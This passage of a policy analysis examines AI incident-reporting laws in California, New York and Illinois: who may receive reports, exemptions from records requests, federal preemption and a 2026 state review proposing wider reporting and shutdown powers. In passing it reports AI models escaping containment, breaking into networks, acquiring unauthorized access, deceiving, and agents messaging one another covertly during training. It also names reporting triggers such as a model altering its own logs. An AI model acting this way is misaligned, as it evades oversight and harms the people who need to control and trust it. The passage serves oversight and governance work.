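SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident reports and reports from covered employees to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. Sharing is optional, so Cal OES could send an incident report to the FBI on the day it arrives or never share it at all.

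Internal-use summaries are not on the list, and only personnel with a specific need to know may see them. The statute does not specify whose personnel, so a lawyer in the Attorney General's office investigating the company might qualify. But legislators allowed Cal OES to send two other kinds of document elsewhere and left out the summaries, which suggests that they meant the summaries to stay within Cal OES. The Attorney General could still subpoena the company for its own copy, if he knew there was something worth requesting.

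The wording is also ambiguous for incidents with unreleased models. The need-to-know limit applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and a company must state in every incident report whether internal use was involved. Read literally, the limit would therefore cover a report on something like the Hugging Face intrusion, even though another clause lets Cal OES send incident reports to legislators. The limit was probably meant only for summaries, since it appears in the subdivision about them, but a cautious state lawyer might still withhold the incident report.

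California's constitution required legislators to justify exempting all three kinds of document from public-records requests. They said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption has no end date, so it would still apply to a request made in 2040 about an incident in 2027.

New York's rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), are looser on sharing.

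| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may receive incident reports | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities, at DIGIT's discretion |
| Who may receive internal-use summaries | No recipients listed | Other governmental entities, at DIGIT's discretion |
| Sending documents to the Attorney General | No special rule | DIGIT must consider it, for reports and summaries alike |
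| Risks to trade secrets and security | The state must strongly consider them before sharing | DIGIT may consider them |
| Who may see summaries | Personnel with "a specific need to know" | Personnel "authorized to know" |

New York's law does not limit "other governmental entities" to New York agencies, so DIGIT could apparently send a San Francisco company's summary to the California Legislature, even though the Legislature might not be able to get the same document from Cal OES.

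New York also exempts these documents from its public-records law, but the exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to assessments of internal use under section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could try to use the mismatch to obtain the summaries, though a judge would probably follow what legislators meant. Copies that DIGIT sends to another government body have their own exemption, but only under New York's records law. A federal agency or another state would have to apply its own records law.

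Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. They think these assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to act on that subject. Most of the effort behind a report goes into producing it, so they think a state that files it away makes little use of that effort. They would also share selected information with close allies and with companies at risk from a newly discovered software flaw. SB 53's list of permitted recipients includes neither foreign governments nor companies. If an incident report described a flaw in widely used software, Cal OES could send the report to a federal agency, but any warning to the software's users would have to be in its own words.

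### The first yearly report

Cal OES must send its first annual report on critical safety incidents to the Legislature and the governor by 1 January 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an online index of agency reports, lists due dates through 2038 and has a space for a link to each report, which suggests that the public will be able to read them.

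The report may not contain much, because it covers only anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office could therefore leave out the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-known AI incident of 2026, which it decided was not a critical safety incident.

A report with no incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that somebody broke the law and Cal OES hasn't noticed. If a report listed three incidents, legislators might not be able to tell whether they came from companies or from outsiders who had noticed something the companies hadn't reported. Cal OES invites both developers and members of the public to submit incidents on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and SB 53 does not require the office to separate the two in its totals.

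### If a federal rule takes the place of California's

Cal OES can let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, even one that requires no report to California. The standard may be a law, regulation or guidance document, but it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer must declare to Cal OES that it intends to use the standard.

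Suppose a federal agency requires companies to report incidents within ten days, and Cal OES recognizes that rule. A company declares that it will follow the federal rule, and one of its models later injures someone. The company reports the injury to the federal agency on time and has therefore complied with California law. Cal OES may not learn of the incident, in which case it could not review it or count it in its yearly report.

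If the company doesn't report to the federal government either, it has violated SB 53, and California's Attorney General can sue. He would probably need the federal agency to tell him about the missing report, because the company would have sent it to that agency instead of to California. New York avoids most of this problem by requiring a copy of each federal report.

The clause doesn't affect internal-use summaries in either state, so those would keep arriving.

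Neither state appears to have recognized a federal rule so far. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a 1 September alert, treats recognition as a future step, since Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law. It also notes that courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law even though Congress never expressly said so, and that they are less likely to do so when the state law makes room for federal standards.

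The federal government could also try to override the state laws directly. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April that both laws could conflict with President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI regulation. But the order doesn't itself cancel any state law. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a challenge would require further action by a federal agency or a court. Congress has not passed a law that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026. Under its own terms, SB 53 would yield to such a law wherever the two conflicted. SB 53 also overrides any rules on the same subject that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

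### Sharing between states, and the Illinois law

No federal agency collects these reports for the states, but the states could send them to one another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York do this securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. Like Arnold and Llerena, he worries about models that companies run internally.

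The proposal fits New York's law well. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator and can already send both incident reports and summaries to other governments. Sharing them would be an easy way to inform the many states that have no frontier AI law and receive nothing from these companies.

New York can share only what it receives, though, and other states would learn little from a two-paragraph summary. New York will also have nothing to share before its law takes effect in January. California may not be able to share its own reports in return, because its list of recipients does not cover the summaries and does not clearly include other states' agencies for incident reports. Each additional state also adds people who could leak a report and another public-records law that might apply to it. Companies may well write shorter summaries if they expect fifty states to read them.

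Illinois has the third law of this kind, SB 315, which AEI groups with California's and New York's. Unlike the other two, it requires independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its rules on safety frameworks and audits, while California and New York can do so only for incident reporting. However, Illinois seems restrictive about sharing information. Arnold and Llerena use it as their example of a state where important information about internal models could be "locked away".

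None of the three laws lets a company satisfy one state's reporting requirement by filing in another. A company must therefore report an incident separately to California, New York and Illinois, and each state's office may know only what it received.

### What California's own review recommends

On 18 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) says that Newsom wanted to require companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings. He also asked how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of the frameworks that SB 53 already mandates.

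The agency published its recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The Governor of California summarized them in an announcement the same day, and several groups that had read the report described other parts of it. The table shows what the proposals about information would add, though none of them is law yet.

| Proposal | What the state could newly learn | What SB 53 provides now |
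| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider incident reporting | Escapes and break-ins by a company's own models that injure nobody | Loss of control only after a death or injury; deception only if it meets several conditions |
| Transparency about automated AI research | How much of the work of building new models AI does, and how close a company is to a model that designs its own successor | Nothing specific; a summary might mention it |
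| Independent testing during training | Problems in a model that is still unfinished, found by someone outside the company | A summary of the company's own assessment of internal use, if it made one |
| Treating heavy spending on AI research as enough to make a company "large" | Frameworks and internal-use summaries from well-funded companies with few sales | A short release report, and any critical safety incidents |

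The first proposal would probably have the quickest effect. Bonta says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to his office, and under a wider definition the company might have had to report most of them.

If the new law left "loss of control" undefined, as SB 53 does, companies would go on deciding for themselves what to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest instead judging information by how likely it is to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but not necessary.

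The question in their test is the right one, but the company answers it, and its lawyers could decide that nothing about an incident was surprising. A list of observable events would be easier to enforce. For example, a company might have to report whenever a model reaches a network it was not supposed to, uses credentials that nobody gave it, or alters its own activity logs. An official could check each of these against the company's records without determining what the model intended. The list would soon go out of date, which is one reason Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to revise reporting duties by rule, a power Cal OES doesn't have now.

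Reports on automated research would need common definitions even more. Apollo Research reported that AI "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August. Another company could count differently and report 10% or 60% for much the same work, so an official would learn very little from comparing the two figures.

The governor's summary calls for independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment, but it doesn't specify whether the state would receive the results or only a finding that the company had passed. The difference matters because some of the earliest warnings of the July intrusion came from training runs, in which OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another by May.

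California has already enacted part of the structure for such checks. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law includes the mandatory checks of frontier developers that the November report recommends.

The report also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials could also cap the development and use of AI that improves itself. They could hardly use either power well without the information in the table, because they would first have to know that a model was out of control or that research was speeding up.

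The legislature could take up the proposals soon. Newsom leaves office in January. *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of reactions, includes a promise from Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, to move quickly on "full incident reporting", independent verification and shutdown authority. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already has rather than wait.

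The governor's office chose these reactions, and they are all favorable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the incident-reporting proposals were very close to what he would have recommended, but that a lot depended on the details of the legislative text. He also pointed out that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent verifiers.

### The arguments over wider reporting

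OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a month before Newsom's order. Arnold and Llerena observe that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose face more scrutiny than those that don't. A mandatory rule would put OpenAI's competitors under the same scrutiny, which gives OpenAI a practical reason to want one. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI, despite supporting a stronger law, later refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about.

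Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's report, favor gathering evidence before committing to detailed rules. They describe SB 53 as a first step and write that California will need to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also want the state to work out how to sort the incident information it receives. This would become urgent if one company could send 80 reports.

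The first year of SB 53 partly supports this approach. The public learned most of what it knows about the 2026 incidents from voluntary disclosures, outside investigators and the Attorney General, and very little from reports SB 53 required. Cal OES may have learned more in confidence, but legislators can't base a law on documents they may not be allowed to read. If lawmakers are supposed to wait for evidence, they have a good reason to widen reporting duties first. A reporting rule that proves useless is also easier to repeal than a safety standard that companies have spent years building their products around.

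Companies can reasonably object that more reporting puts their trade secrets at risk. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's study because it could help competitors, and rivals would also want to see figures on automated research. The usual answer is that the reports would be confidential. Anthropic was redacting a public document, whereas a filing with the state would be exempt from records requests and only a few people would read it. That answers most of the objection, but people in this field change jobs often. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one now works at Cal OES, another at Anthropic and a third at OpenAI. A need-to-know rule limits how many officials learn a secret, but those officials will still know it after they leave.

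Security is a harder problem. A state office that held detailed accounts of how models had escaped from several companies would be an attractive target for hackers, and wider reporting would make it a more valuable one. Companies could reduce the danger by describing what failed and what harm followed without including working instructions for the attack. They could also hold back technical details until they had fixed the flaw. But secrecy also harms security. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with asking many of the questions that helped people understand the Hugging Face intrusion. Those experts could ask them only because the basic facts were public.

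To limit the work of reporting, Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice while a company is still handling an incident and a fuller report later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, so a company with dozens of minor escapes might file four documents a year instead of one for each escape. This seems manageable for a company that already publishes a 186-page risk report, but it might be harder for a start-up, which would have to report incidents too.

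Wider reporting could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its three cases of unauthorized access by searching old test logs, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some information in anonymous, combined form so that they aren't penalized for being thorough. But an attorney general can't easily act on a report without knowing which company sent it. Legislators might keep company names on reports of serious incidents and allow anonymity for near misses, but they would then have to define the two categories.

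The complaint that state rules conflict has been fairly weak so far, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. It would be stronger if California adopted a wider definition and the other two kept theirs, because a company would then have to judge the same escape under two definitions, or three if New York passed its second bill. The company could avoid most of this work by using the widest definition everywhere and sending all three offices the same report. The states could help by accepting one another's forms, as they can already accept federal standards. A single federal rule would be simpler, but California could stop receiving its own copies of the reports.
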